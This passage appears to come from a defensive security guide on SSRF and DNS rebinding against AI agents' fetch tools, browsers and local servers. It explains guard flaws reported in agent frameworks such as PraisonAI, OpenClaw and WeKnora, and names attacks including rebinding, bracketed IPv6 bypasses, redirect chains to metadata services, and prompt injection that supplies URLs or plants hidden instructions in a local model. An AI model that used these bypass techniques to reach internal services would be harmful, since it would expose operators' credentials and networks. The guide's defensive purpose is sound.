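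The attacker can target an internal machine without knowing its address. DNS lets one name be an alias for another, so the attacker's name can point to a guessed internal name such as `hr.corp.example`. The company's resolver then completes the lookup and returns the private address. A guard should therefore check the final addresses, not only the attacker's first reply.

### From Java applets to browsers

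Jackson and colleagues trace the first rebinding attack to Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*. The attack got around Java's rule for applets, small programs that a web page could download and run in the browser. An applet was supposed to connect only to the machine that had served it. According to *Securing Java*, Java looked up both machines and treated them as the same if their lists of addresses had any entry in common. An attacker could therefore add a target machine's address to the list for their own domain, and Java would let the applet connect to that machine. IEEE's *Java security not so hot?*, a notice dated 23 February 1996, warned that an applet running behind a firewall could attack other machines there.

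Java's developers later restricted an applet to the exact IP address that had served it. In 2001, researchers described the version of the attack shown in the timeline, where the DNS answer changes between lookups. In response, browsers began pinning names, keeping the first answer for a fixed time regardless of its TTL.

In work first published in 2007, Jackson and colleagues showed that browser pinning worked poorly. Internet Explorer 7 pinned a name to an address for 30 minutes, but if the name had several addresses and the current server stopped responding, the browser switched to another address within a second. An attacker could cause this switch by refusing a connection. Plug-ins such as Java kept their own pins, so the browser and a plug-in could hold different addresses for the same name.

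Researchers tested the attack by buying Flash advertisements for three nights at $10 a night. Browsers displayed the advertisement 50,951 times, and the attack reached a test server in the researchers' laboratory 30,636 times (60.1%), without anyone having to click. The attack succeeded only 36.4% of the time on Mac OS, which cached DNS answers despite their zero TTL. The Flash version of the attack took about a fifth of a second.

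An agent's fetch tool has an easier problem than those browsers. A browser lets scripts from a name read everything else under that name, so it has to stop the name from moving between owners over many requests. To do this, it keeps the name pinned to an address for a long time, which causes trouble when a site legitimately moves. A fetch tool only has to ensure that each connection goes to an address the guard has checked. It can look up the name again for the next request, as long as the guard checks the new answer too.

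### Look up once, then connect by number

In outline, the repair for a direct connection looks like this:

```
function open_checked(scheme, host, port):
    if host is a numeric address:
        answers = [host]
    else:
        answers = lookup_all(host)      # IPv4 and IPv6
    refuse if the lookup failed or answers is empty

    checked = []
    for address in answers:
        address = unwrap_ipv4(address)
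        refuse unless is_public(address)
        add address to checked

    for address in checked:
        conn = connect(address, port)   # no further lookup
        if conn failed: try the next address
        refuse unless peer_address(conn) == address
        if scheme is "https":
            start_tls(conn, name = host, verify = true)
        return conn

    refuse
```

The tool then sends the request over `conn`, with the original name in the Host header. The important line is `connect(address, port)`, which takes a numeric address and so needs no DNS lookup.

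The guard has to collect every address the lookup returns because the connecting code might use any of them. If it checks only the first IPv4 address, it misses a private IPv6 address from the same lookup. The pseudocode rejects the host if any address is forbidden. Dropping the forbidden addresses and using the rest would also be safe, and it would break fewer sites, since some organisations give a server both a public and a private address. Rejecting the host is simpler and makes a suspicious lookup result visible in the logs.

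The guard refuses the connection on any error. If the lookup times out, the guard has no address to check, and a later lookup may well succeed.

To confirm the peer address, the tool asks the operating system which address the connection reached and compares it with the one it checked. If the tool connected directly by IP address, the two should always match, so this step mainly protects against mistakes in the program, such as a library that looks up the name again or reuses a connection opened elsewhere. It can't detect a router further along that forwards the traffic to a different machine. The check should run before the tool sends anything, including credentials.

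### Deciding whether an address is public

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps registries of special-purpose addresses, one for IPv4 and one for IPv6. They record whether each range is globally reachable. These are the ranges that matter most to a fetch tool; the number after the slash is how many leading bits the addresses in a range share:

| Range | Use |
|---|---|
| `127.0.0.0/8`, `::1` | Loopback |
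| `192.168.0.0/16`, `172.16.0.0/12`, `10.0.0.0/8` | IPv4 networks inside homes and organisations |
| `fc00::/7` | Private IPv6 networks, including AWS's IPv6 metadata address |
| `169.254.0.0/16`, `fe80::/10` | Link-local addresses, including AWS's IPv4 metadata address |
| `100.64.0.0/10` | Shared by internet providers' customers and used inside some clouds |
| `0.0.0.0/8` | "This network"; on Linux, connecting to `0.0.0.0` reaches the local machine |
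| `192.0.2.0/24`, `198.51.100.0/24`, `203.0.113.0/24` | Documentation |
| `224.0.0.0/4`, `240.0.0.0/4` | Multicast, which addresses groups of machines, and reserved space |

A working guard would refuse both addresses in the timeline, including 203.0.113.10, which is in a documentation range. IANA lists multicast addresses in separate registries, so a guard built only from the special-purpose registries needs to add the multicast ranges.

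A list of forbidden ranges goes out of date when IANA reserves another one. For IPv6, a guard can instead refuse everything outside `2000::/3`, the only range from which IANA has so far allocated ordinary public addresses, along with the special-purpose ranges inside it. This also blocks old ranges that programmers forget, such as `fec0::/10`, which was once meant for private sites.

Some IPv6 addresses contain an IPv4 address. These are three ways of embedding 192.0.2.1, whose four bytes are `c0 00 02 01` in hexadecimal:

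| Form | Example | Where the IPv4 address is |
|---|---|---|
| IPv4-mapped | `::ffff:c000:201` | Last 32 bits |
| NAT64, which connects IPv6-only networks to IPv4 sites | `64:ff9b::c000:201` | Last 32 bits |
| 6to4, an old way to carry IPv6 over IPv4 | `2002:c000:201::` | The 32 bits after `2002` |

If the guard doesn't extract the IPv4 address from three IPv6 forms that can contain one, a private IPv4 address can pass as an unfamiliar IPv6 address. In *Day 14*, a developer's post in Chinese, wycats (2026) lists 13 forbidden IPv4 ranges and says that omitting these three forms would make all 13 useless.

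NVD's *CVE-2026-49857 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this fault in auth-fetch-mcp, which fetches pages that require a login. Its guard looked for a dotted IPv4 address inside the IPv6 address, but the URL parser had already rewritten the address in hexadecimal, so the guard didn't recognise loopback. A guard should convert an address to its 4 or 16 bytes and compare those, because the same address can be written as text in many ways.

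The guard can refuse all 6to4 addresses with little disruption, since hardly anyone uses them now. It should not refuse all NAT64 addresses, because on an IPv6-only network the resolver may create one for every site that has only IPv4. Instead, the guard should extract the IPv4 address embedded in the NAT64 address and check that. Some networks use their own NAT64 prefix instead of `64:ff9b::/96`, and the operator has to add it to the guard's settings.

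No registry can identify an internal service that a company runs on a public address. Only the company knows that the address is sensitive, so it has to add the address to the forbidden list or use a host allowlist.

### Retries, connection pools and TLS

A retry should use another address from the checked list or start the whole procedure again. It shouldn't go back to the original URL, because the library could then look up the address again without a check. Many libraries try IPv4 and IPv6 addresses almost at the same time and keep whichever connection succeeds first. This is safe if every address they try comes from the checked list.

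HTTP libraries save time by keeping connections open in a pool after a request finishes and reusing them for later requests to the same host. Reusing a checked connection is safe, because it stays connected to the same address even if the DNS record changes. But if the pool is shared with code that has no guard, that code may already have opened a connection to an internal machine under the same host name. The library may then reuse that connection without a lookup or a new connection, so the guard won't run. A fetch tool should therefore have its own client and pool. The pool should also close old connections after a while, so that changes to the rules take effect.

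TLS, the encryption used by `https`, limits rebinding but doesn't prevent it. An internal server normally has no valid certificate for `a1.other.example`, so a properly configured library closes the connection before sending the path or any credentials. By then it has connected to the internal machine, which can be enough to reveal an open port. The attacker can also use an `http` URL, which involves no certificate, and the AWS metadata service uses plain HTTP. A valid certificate doesn't make a destination safe, because an attacker can get one for their own domain.

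When pinning a connection, the library should connect to the checked IP address but use the original hostname for the Host header, the TLS handshake and the certificate check. If the program instead replaces the hostname in the URL with the IP address, the library puts that address in the Host header and expects a certificate for it. A server that hosts many sites then can't identify the requested site, and the certificate check usually fails. Turning off certificate verification avoids the error but lets anyone on the network path impersonate the site.

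### Where the check goes in real libraries

Most developers don't open connections themselves, so the check has to go inside an HTTP library. agnt, a toolkit for building agents in Rust, now does this. Version 0.2 looked up the name, checked the addresses, and gave the original URL to an HTTP library called ureq, which looked up the name again. The newer code replaces ureq's resolver with one that looks up the name, refuses the whole answer if any address is forbidden, and otherwise returns the addresses for ureq to use. Since ureq has no other way to look up a name, it connects using the same answer that was checked.

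The same resolver compares the host with an optional allowlist before it sends a query, so a refused name doesn't leak through DNS. It has no access to the URL's scheme, so a separate check handles that. The connection goes only to an address that passed the resolver's check, but version 0.3.1 can still approve an unsafe address because it doesn't unwrap IPv4 addresses inside IPv6 or refuse `100.64.0.0/10`.

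Other libraries offer hooks at different points:

| Library | Hook | When it runs | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go's `net.Dialer` | `Control` | After the lookup, just before each connection | Go ignores it if the program also sets `ControlContext` |
| Node.js `http` and `https` | `lookup` | When the library needs to look up a name | It doesn't run for numeric hosts |
| libcurl | `CURLOPT_RESOLVE` | Before the transfer, to supply addresses for a host and port | Other hosts and ports still use an ordinary lookup |
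| libcurl | `CURLOPT_OPENSOCKETFUNCTION` | After the lookup, before each new connection | It doesn't run when libcurl reuses a connection |

Go's hook is the simplest to use correctly. It receives the numeric address and port that Go is about to connect to, and it can stop the attempt by returning an error. This works regardless of how many lookups came earlier or whether the URL contained a name or a number. The agwa.name article on SSRF in Go uses this hook.

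Node's `lookup` option replaces the function that turns a hostname into IP addresses, so a guard can use it to return only addresses it has checked. Node skips this function when the URL already contains an IP address, so the guard has to check those URLs separately. Recent versions of Node may also request all of a hostname's addresses at once, and the guard has to check every address it returns. Node's built-in `fetch` doesn't use the `http` module's agents, so a guard attached to those agents doesn't protect `fetch` calls.

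In libcurl, `CURLOPT_RESOLVE` suits a guard that has already looked up the address, while the socket callback can inspect the address libcurl has chosen and refuse it. Using both is sensible because the callback still works if libcurl needs an address the program didn't supply. Another callback, `CURLOPT_PREREQFUNCTION`, runs once the connection is ready and before libcurl sends the request. It receives the peer's address and also runs for reused connections, so it is a good place for the final check.

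These hooks check the address of the machine the library connects to directly. If the library uses a proxy, that is the proxy's address, and the proxy looks up the website's name itself. Stuttard (2007) made this point about browsers in *DNS pinning and web proxies*. A guard that relies on a hook should turn off automatic proxy settings, unless the proxy does the checking.

Developers can also use an existing package. Help Net Security's *Microsoft AntiSSRF open-source library helps block server-side request forgery* (2026) describes one for .NET and Node.js that checks both URLs and connections. Its policies can deny every address the developer hasn't listed, and can require or deny particular headers. For MCP, *Safe Fetch MCP Server* describes a fetch tool that looks up each name once, unwraps IPv6 addresses and uses a custom lookup hook to pin the connection to the address it checked.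 Its developers say it blocks cloud metadata even when an operator permits local addresses.

An operator who can't change the tool can add protection at the organisation's DNS resolver. Jackson and colleagues released dnswall, a program that stops outside names from resolving to internal addresses. It protects every program that uses the resolver, but it can't block a URL that contains a numeric IP address, because that URL needs no DNS lookup.

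### How real guards have failed

Faults reported in agent software in 2026 often look alike, since each lets an agent fetch an internal page. Their causes differ, and pinning alone would have repaired only one of these:

| Software | What went wrong | Would pinning alone have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI | The guard never looked up the name | No, because it hadn't checked any address |
| OpenClaw | The HTTP client looked up the name again | Yes |
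| CodeWhale | A failed lookup let the request continue | No, because the failure skipped the pinning |
| mcp-fetch | An empty answer counted as safe | No, because there was no address to pin |

The page-reading tools in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, had a guard that recognised loopback and private addresses in several spellings but returned "not blocked" for any ordinary name. According to OSV's *praisonaiagents* (2026), an attacker could bypass the guard without rebinding, by publishing a permanent DNS record that pointed to an internal address. A comment in the code described the guard as checking the address a name resolved to. The researcher disproved this by replacing the lookup function with one that always raised an error. The guard still approved the name, so it had never called the function.

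The fault has at least two identifiers. OSV lists it as PYSEC-2026-3535, and Miggo's *praisonaiagents* gives the same description. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55526* describes the same missing lookup. It lists 1.6.58 as the fixed version, but OSV lists 1.6.59, so users should install 1.6.59 or later. An earlier fix covered more spellings of numeric addresses but did not address hostnames.

The repair that SecureLayer7 describes calls Python's `gethostbyname` and refuses names that don't resolve. That closes the original hole, but the function returns only one IPv4 address, and the HTTP client can still look up the name again itself. SecureLayer7 says the repair copied a pattern from PraisonAI's web crawler, and the same page lists a separate DNS rebinding vulnerability in that crawler. OSV gives better advice, which is to check every address and pin the connection to a checked one.

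The flaw in the search tool mcp-searxng had the same cause, since its guard also checked only the text of the name and didn't look up its address. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53791 · Npm · Mcp-Searxng* (2026) calls the flaw a DNS rebinding bypass, which may lead developers to look for a timing problem and miss the absent lookup.

OpenClaw's `web_fetch` tool is a real example of DNS rebinding risk. According to VulDB's *openclaw <=2026-1-26 SSRF* (2026), versions up to 2026.1.26 called `assertPublicHostname` to check that the hostname was public, then made the HTTP request separately. The check was correct when it ran, but the request relied on a new DNS answer, as in the timeline.

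CodeWhale, a coding agent formerly called deepseek-tui, pinned its connections, but if the first lookup failed, it let the request continue on the assumption that the request would fail too. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-75856* describes a test in which a DNS server refused the early queries and then returned a loopback address. Version 0.8.64 refuses the request when the lookup fails. SecureLayer7 presents control of the container's DNS resolver as easy to arrange, but its researchers configured the test container themselves, which an outside attacker normally can't do. The fix is still necessary because the name server for an attacker's own domain could produce the same failures.

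mcp-fetch mishandled the square brackets that surround an IPv6 address in a URL. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347* (2026), its guard didn't remove the brackets, so it treated the address as a hostname and tried to look it up. The lookup returned no addresses, and the guard reported the target as safe. The HTTP client then removed the brackets and connected. A check such as "refuse if any address is private" always passes an empty list, so the pseudocode tests for an empty answer first. VulnCheck's *mcp-fetch through 1.6.3 Server-Side Request Forgery via Unstripped IPv6 Literal Brackets* gives 1.6.3 as the last affected version.

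Another package, mcp-fetch-server, has had two SSRF repairs. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package* (2025) describes a flaw in versions before 1.1.0. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), dated 2 December, describes another in versions from 1.1.0 until the repair in 1.2.0. It places the new flaw in two functions, `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`, and the second name suggests that the package already checked addresses after a lookup. The record rates the attack as needing no special conditions, and there was no known exploitation when it appeared. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports SSRF fixes in the MCP servers of these larger organisations.

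Pydantic AI, a Python framework for agents, originally did not check the addresses it downloaded from. Fluid Attacks' *Server-side request forgery (SSRF) In pydantic-ai-slim* explains that the fault affected applications that accepted message history from outside users. A message could include a file's URL, and the server would download the file without the model calling a tool.

Version 1.56.0 permits only `http` and `https`, looks up the host before the request, and blocks private, loopback, link-local and shared addresses. It also blocks the whole 6to4 range and checks each redirect. Developers can permit local addresses with the `allow-local` setting, but three cloud metadata addresses stay blocked. This is useful because a developer who wants to reach one internal image server probably doesn't want to expose the machine's cloud credentials. One of the three, 100.100.100.200, is in the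 shared range that agnt's code omits.

Looking up the name before the request prevents rebinding, as the advisory claims, but only if the connection uses the address from that lookup. OpenClaw's guard also looked up names first, so the lookup alone isn't enough. The advisory doesn't explain how Pydantic AI makes the connection use the address it checked. Its list of ranges also leaves out the IPv4-mapped and NAT64 forms, so developers who copy it should unwrap those addresses before checking them.

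### Rebinding against an agent's own local services

An attacker can also use rebinding to reach the agent's machine through a browser. Many agent tools run a small web server on loopback and trust any connection to it, including one from the developer's browser, which runs scripts from strangers' websites. If a developer opens a page at `a1.other.example` and the attacker then changes that name's address to 127.0.0.1, the page's script can send requests to the local server and read the replies, because the browser treats the server as part of the same site.

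NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running agents, was open to this attack in one configuration (CVE-2026-65105). The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) attributes the fault to a Windows setup that exposed Ollama, a program for running models locally, without authentication. According to SC Media's *Nvidia NemoClaw vulnerability allows full control of AI agent’s local model server*, a malicious website could list the installed models and add hidden instructions to them. Those instructions would then accompany every message the agent sent.

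Pinning the agent's outgoing connections doesn't help here, because the browser makes the connection. The local server has to refuse it, which it can do reliably by checking the Host header. The browser fills in that header from the URL, and a page's script can't change it. In a rebinding attack, the header contains `a1.other.example` instead of `localhost`. Jackson and colleagues recommended that servers reject unexpected Host values, and a local server can accept only the few names and addresses it uses.

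Checking the Origin header, which identifies the site whose page made a request, solves a related problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes a local server for the Cline coding assistant that accepted WebSocket connections from any website. WebSocket is a protocol for two-way connections, and browsers don't stop pages from opening them to `localhost`. The attack didn't need rebinding, and the Host header would have looked normal, but the Origin header would have contained the attacker's site. A server should compare each header with a fixed list of allowed values for that header. Comparing Origin with Host isn't enough, because under rebinding both contain the attacker's domain name.

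The local server should also require authentication, such as a random token that it creates at startup and gives only to its own client. Paperclip, a platform for managing agents, treated every loopback request in its local development mode as coming from an administrator. SC Media's *Paperclip authorization bug exploited, leads to control plane takeover* describes how a web page could use rebinding to import a malicious agent configuration and run commands on the developer's machine. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs recommends both authentication and host-name checks for such tools. Host and Origin checks stop browsers, but any other program on the machine can forge those headers, so only authentication can keep it out.

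## What if a redirect, a browser or a proxy makes the connection?

Pinning ties one connection to one checked address, but a single tool call can lead to many connections, and each needs the same checks as the first. A server can redirect the request, a browser can load dozens more files for a page, and a program such as Git can contact hosts that don't appear in its command line.

### Following redirects one at a time

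A redirect has a status code such as 301 or 302 and gives its new URL in a `Location` header. Under RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for web requests, a client may follow it automatically but doesn't have to. A fetch tool should turn automatic following off in its HTTP library and run the loop itself:

```
function fetch(start, secrets):
    url = parse_checked(start)
    for attempt in 0 to 5:             # one request, five redirects
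        conn = open_checked(url.scheme, url.host, url.port)
        response = send_get(conn, url, secrets)
        if response is not a redirect: return response

        refuse if response.location is missing, or contains
            a backslash, whitespace or control characters
        next = parse_checked(resolve(response.location, base = url))
        refuse if url.scheme is "https" and next.scheme is "http"
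        if origin(next) != origin(url): secrets = none
        url = next
    refuse
```

`parse_checked` applies the rules for a URL's text, and `open_checked`, from earlier, pins a connection to a checked address. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port.

Suppose the tool has an API key for `docs.example.com`, and the servers send three redirects:

| URL requested | `Location` in the response | What the guard does |
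|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.example.com/guide` | `/en/guide` | The origin is the same, so it keeps the key and checks the address again |
| `https://docs.example.com/en/guide` | `//files.library.test/guide` | The host is new, so it removes the key, then checks the address |
| `https://files.library.test/guide` | `https://a2.other.example/start` | The text passes, but the lookup returns 10.0.0.5, so it refuses |

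A guard would have allowed the whole chain if it checked only the first URL, or if it checked the text of every URL but looked up only the first hostname.

The second `Location` begins with two slashes, so it gives a new host and keeps only the scheme. A guard that assumes any value starting with a slash is a path on the same site would send the key to `files.library.test`. The guard also has to resolve a relative `Location` against the URL that produced the redirect, which after the first hop is no longer the URL in the tool call.

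Under the standard, a client following a redirect should remove or update `Authorization` and `Cookie` headers that the HTTP library added, but need only consider removing those that the calling program added. Agents' tools often attach keys, sometimes in a header such as `X-API-Key` that the library won't recognise as secret, so the tool has to remove them. In the loop, the secrets stay removed even if the chain returns to the first site. Otherwise, another site could choose a page on the first site and have the tool request it with the user's credentials.

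Libraries differ in whether they send credentials after a redirect, and some have changed, so developers should test their own. According to curl's manual entry for *--location*, curl sends credentials only to the initial host. The entry for *--location-trusted* counts a change of hostname, scheme or port as a different host. The Fetch Standard, which browsers follow, used to be less strict, but Sõrmus (2025) pointed out in the standard's issue tracker that it now drops `Authorization` when a redirect crosses origins.

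The loop sends only GET requests. A tool that also submits data has to handle 307 redirects carefully, because a client that follows one automatically must keep the original method. If a permitted site answers a POST with a 307, the client could send the same data to a different host.

The RFC Editor advises clients to detect redirect loops, but a server can also redirect endlessly without repeating a URL. Limiting the number of redirects stops both. With a limit of five redirects and a 10-second timeout for each request, a fetch could still take a minute, so the tool also needs an overall deadline.

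Host allowlists also depend on this loop. Many websites have a page that forwards visitors to whatever URL the link contains. If an operator permits `library.test` and the guard checks only the first URL, a link through such a page there can send the agent, and any private data in the link, to any site.

Putting the address check in a connection hook provides part of the protection automatically. Go's hook also covers connections that follow a redirect, though developers still need the loop for the URL rules and the credentials. Node's `lookup` hook is riskier because it doesn't run for numeric hosts. If the guard checks for a numeric host only in the first URL, it will miss a redirect to a numeric private address.

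### PraisonAI's crawler

PraisonAI's `web_crawl` tool checked only the first URL. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55524* (2026), the tool looked up the hostname once, refused private, loopback and link-local addresses, and passed the original URL to the HTTP library httpx with automatic redirects turned on. If httpx wasn't installed, the tool used Python's `urllib`, which also follows redirects. An attacker's public page could redirect the tool to an internal service, and the tool would return that service's response. httpx also looked up the hostname again, which allowed DNS rebinding, so the two faults needed separate fixes.

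Debian's *CVE-2026-55523*, which covers the redirect, describes the faulty check as an incomplete fix for SSRF flaws already reported in the same tool.

PraisonAI 1.6.58 turns off automatic redirects, checks the address at every hop and pins each connection, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55524*. PraisonAI's file tools already had automatic redirects turned off, but its crawler used separate fetching code without that setting. If several tools in a package open URLs, they should share one fetch function so that a fix applies to all of them.

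### What a headless browser loads

Many pages build their content with scripts, so some fetch tools use a headless browser, which runs without a window under another program's control. The browser looks up hostnames itself, so a check in the tool's own code doesn't control which address the browser connects to.

WeKnora, Tencent's software for agents that answer questions from documents, had a flaw in versions up to 0.2.14 that let an attacker bypass its URL check. GCVE's *GHSA-H6GW-8F77-MMMP* (2026) traces the flaw through the code. A function called `validateParams` checked the URL and refused private addresses. WeKnora then passed the unchanged URL to a headless browser, which looked up the hostname again before connecting. The researcher used a name server that changed its answer after the first query, and got WeKnora to return a page from the loopback address of the machine it was running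 on. Version 0.3.0 fixes the flaw.

The advisory rates the flaw, CVE-2026-30858, as high severity, based on the assumption that the attacker needs no account. MITRE's *CVE-2026-30858* (2026) rates it 6.5 out of 10, based on the assumption that the attacker has limited access. The higher rating seems more accurate for an agent that reads strangers' pages, because a prompt injection can supply the URL while a legitimate user is logged in.

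Even pinning the first page perfectly would leave most of the browser's traffic unchecked. The page's HTML can make the browser load images, style sheets, scripts and frames (other web pages shown inside the first) from any number of hosts. The scripts can request more URLs and open WebSockets. According to curl's documentation, browsers also redirect by means other than HTTP. For example, a script can send the browser to a new page after the first one has loaded.

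A browser normally prevents a script from reading another site's pages, but that rule doesn't apply to an agent controlling the browser. If an attacker's page puts an internal page in a frame, and the internal server allows framing, the internal page's content can appear in the agent's screenshot. The model may then repeat that content, or follow an injected instruction to send it somewhere.

### Interception, resolver rules and a forced proxy

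An operator can control a browser's requests at three points:

| Method | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request interception | The full URL of a request | It runs before the lookup, so it can't check the address |
| Resolver rules | Which address a name leads to | The operator has to know the names in advance |
| Forced proxy | The host, port and address of each connection | It can't read the path of an `https` URL |

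With request interception, the program controlling the browser runs a function before the browser sends a request, and that function can block the request. In Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers, the function runs once, before the first request, and the browser then follows any redirects on its own, according to Playwright's *Network*. A guard that relies on this function therefore repeats PraisonAI's mistake. The browser also sends any headers the function adds with every redirected request, except cookies, which it takes from its own store. A tool that adds an API key this way could send the key to every site in the redirect chain.

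Some requests never reach the function. A website can install a service worker, a script that handles the site's requests in the background and can hide them from Playwright's interception. Operators can block service workers with a setting, which is sensible for an agent's browser. Operators who need service workers can't check every request this way. Playwright's *Service Workers* warns that interception doesn't yet cover requests for updated versions of a worker's main script. WebSocket connections need a separate handler.

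Interception is stronger if the guard fetches the page itself, over a pinned connection, and gives the content to the browser. Playwright supports this, and the browser makes no network request. The guard has to follow redirects first, because Chromium and Firefox will follow any redirect it gives them without calling the interception function again. But if the guard follows a redirect to another site and returns the final page, the browser treats that page as part of the first site. Its relative links may break, and its scripts run with the first site's privileges. It's safer to have the browser open the final URL as a new page instead, with a new check.

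Resolver rules tell the browser which address to use for a name. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, accepts them at startup through the option `--host-resolver-rules`. The guard can look up `docs.example.com`, check the address, and start the browser with rules that map the name to that address and make all other lookups fail. The browser still uses the original name for the certificate check. This method suits a test site or a company's own application, but on the open web a page from one host may need files from 20 others, and the guard can't list them before the page loads.

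A forced proxy handles unknown hosts because the browser has to make each connection through it. But according to Chromium's *Proxy support*, Chromium connects directly to `localhost` names, loopback addresses and link-local addresses, including all of `169.254.0.0/16`. The AWS metadata service is in that range, so a browser with a correctly configured proxy still contacts it directly by default. Chromium bypasses the proxy for these addresses because, on ordinary computers, a proxy could otherwise impersonate local services that the browser trusts.

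Operators can remove the exception by adding `<-loopback>` to the proxy bypass list. This doesn't work if the browser uses a PAC script, a small program that selects a proxy for each URL. Proxy settings can also include a direct connection as a fallback. If the proxy stops responding, Chromium tries the fallback, and for the next five minutes it tries the proxy last. An agent's browser should have no direct fallback, so that its requests fail if the proxy stops responding.

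### Programs that fetch for themselves

When an agent runs `git clone https://docs.example.com/project.git`, the guard can read the URL in the arguments and check the address beforehand. Git then does its own lookup, as WeKnora's browser did, and makes the connection.

The guard can give Git a checked address with `http.curloptResolve` and refuse redirects with `http.followRedirects=false`. By default, Git follows redirects for its first request to a remote server. The checked address applies only to the host the guard knows about, though. A repository can contain submodules, which are links to other repositories, and a clone with submodules enabled also contacts their servers. Neither setting has any effect when a Git URL uses SSH.

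A package manager's connections are harder for the guard to predict from its arguments. The command `pip install requests` contains no URL, because pip gets the address of the package index from its configuration. Pip also downloads the package's dependencies. Some packages run their own code during installation, and that code can open any connection the operating system permits.

Many of these programs accept a proxy through the environment variables `http_proxy` and `https_proxy`. Hoody's *HTTPS tunnelling*, a hosting vendor's guide, shows `git clone` and `pip install` working this way. The agent's tool can set the variables before it starts any program, so that the proxy checks connections the guard couldn't have predicted. But a program can ignore the variables, and a command can change them.

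### One service that looks up, decides and connects

An egress proxy can apply the same address check to the fetch tool, the browser and every child process. For an `https` URL, it works like this:

1. The client sends the proxy a request such as `CONNECT files.library.test:443`.
2. The proxy compares the host and port with its policy for that client.
3. It looks up the name, checks the addresses and connects to one that passed.
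4. It tells the client that the tunnel is open, then passes data in both directions.
5. The client starts TLS through the tunnel and checks the website's certificate.

The client never looks up the website's name, so an attacker has no second lookup to exploit through rebinding. If the site redirects to a new host, the client has to request another tunnel, and the proxy checks that host the same way.

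The payments company Stripe built such a proxy for webhooks, the messages its servers send to URLs chosen by customers. According to Stripe's *Smokescreen*, the proxy looks up each requested name and checks that the address is publicly routable and outside Stripe's internal network. Without this check, a customer could have used the webhook system to scan that network. An agent that opens URLs from strangers' pages creates a similar risk.

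Smokescreen can identify each client by its TLS certificate and give each one its own policy:

- Under `open`, the client may contact any host.
- Under `report`, it may contact any host, but the proxy logs a warning for hosts outside the client's list.
- Under `enforce`, the proxy refuses hosts outside the list.

An operator could give a package installer an `enforce` policy that lists only the package index, and give a research agent's fetch tool an `open` policy, which relies on the address check. In Smokescreen, a client's own list of allowed domains overrides the global deny list, so an old entry in the client's list can keep a blocked site reachable.

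The `report` policy helps operators find out which hosts a program needs, but it doesn't block any of them. A guide by the hosting company Fly.io, also called *Smokescreen*, shows a log entry for a connection to `fly.io` on port 443. The entry records that the proxy allowed the connection but would have denied it under `enforce`.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance on redirects and internal addresses recommends that clients apply the same rules to redirect targets as to the original URLs, and consider checking each hop themselves. It also recommends that operators who run clients on servers consider an egress proxy, such as Smokescreen. The guidance covers URLs that a client fetches while logging in to a tool server, but the same measures suit any fetch tool.

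Fly.io's *You should know about Server-Side Request Forgery* argues that a proxy frees application code from having to check every URL. That is true for internal addresses, but the application still has to protect its credentials. When one `https` site redirects to another, the proxy carries two encrypted tunnels and can't detect whether the client sent the first site's API key to the second.

### Paths, parsers and direct routes

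The proxy can't read the path or query of an `https` URL because the client encrypts them before they enter the tunnel. The tool therefore still has to enforce OpenAI's rule that the exact URL must already be public, and stop private data in a query from reaching a permitted host.

Some operators have the proxy decrypt the traffic. They add their own certificate authority to the agent's machine, and the proxy then presents a certificate for each site, reads the request and encrypts it again. This lets the proxy apply rules to URL paths, but it can also read every password and key sent through it, and programs that accept only a site's usual certificate stop working.

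If a proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, the host it checks may not be the site the client reaches. A large content network may serve thousands of sites from the same addresses. If the network allows it, a client can ask the proxy for a tunnel to a permitted site and then request a different site inside it. An operator who permits a host on a shared network should find out whether the network allows this.

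The proxy can also contain the kind of parsing bug it's supposed to guard against. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-29188*, square brackets around a hostname let a request bypass Smokescreen's deny list. The bug affected plain HTTP requests but not HTTPS, and version 0.0.4 fixed it. An allowlist would probably have refused the request, since the bracketed hostname wouldn't have matched any entry.

An egress proxy protects only the connections that go through it, so the operator has to block every other route out of the agent's environment. This includes UDP, which browsers can use for audio and video calls without going through an HTTP proxy. The operating system can enforce the block from outside the agent's process. The operator can also block public DNS, because the proxy does the lookups. This closes the direct DNS channel that BeyondTrust found in AWS's sandbox. The proxy must still check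 the host against its policy before looking it up, or an agent could leak data in the hostnames it asks the proxy to contact.

The client also shouldn't run without its proxy. FastMCP, a Python framework for MCP servers, has a mode in which its URL check relies on the proxy to protect the connection. The check raises an error if no configured proxy would carry the request, so a missing setting doesn't lead to an unprotected fetch.

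### Metadata services that require a token

A cloud metadata service can still block a request that gets past the guard. According to SecureLayer7, the `web_crawl` flaw exposed cloud credentials only on machines that still accepted version 1 of AWS's metadata service, which answers a simple GET request. Version 2 requires a PUT request and a session token, but it helps only if the operator makes it compulsory, because a machine that accepts both versions is still exposed through version 1.

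This works well against redirects, because a `Location` header can supply a new URL but can't turn a GET into a PUT or add the token header. Google Cloud and Azure instead require a fixed header with every metadata request, which a redirect can't add either. AWS's service also refuses token requests that contain an `X-Forwarded-For` header, which many proxies add. Operators can limit the token response to a single network hop, which usually keeps it from reaching a container that has its own network.

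The token requirement is a weaker barrier against a browser. If DNS rebinding makes the browser treat the metadata service as part of the attacker's site, a script may be able to send the PUT request, read the token and use it. Tokens give no protection against a command that the agent runs directly on the machine, because ordinary cloud software obtains tokens the same way. For an agent that runs browsers or commands, the operator should block the route to the metadata service, and should give the machine no cloud role unless the agent's work requires one.

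## Why does checking the text of a shell command fail?

A shell rewrites a command before running it, so a guard that checks the original text checks something different from what the program will receive. The rewritten command also depends on variables and files that don't appear in the original text. An agent's tool can avoid the problem by starting programs without a shell. If the agent needs pipelines, the tool can accept a small part of the shell's language and refuse the rest.

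### How a line becomes a list of arguments

The POSIX standard, which The Open Group (2024) publishes, defines the language that most Unix shells build on. A shell first divides the line into words and operators, such as `;` and `|`. It then processes the words of each command in this order:

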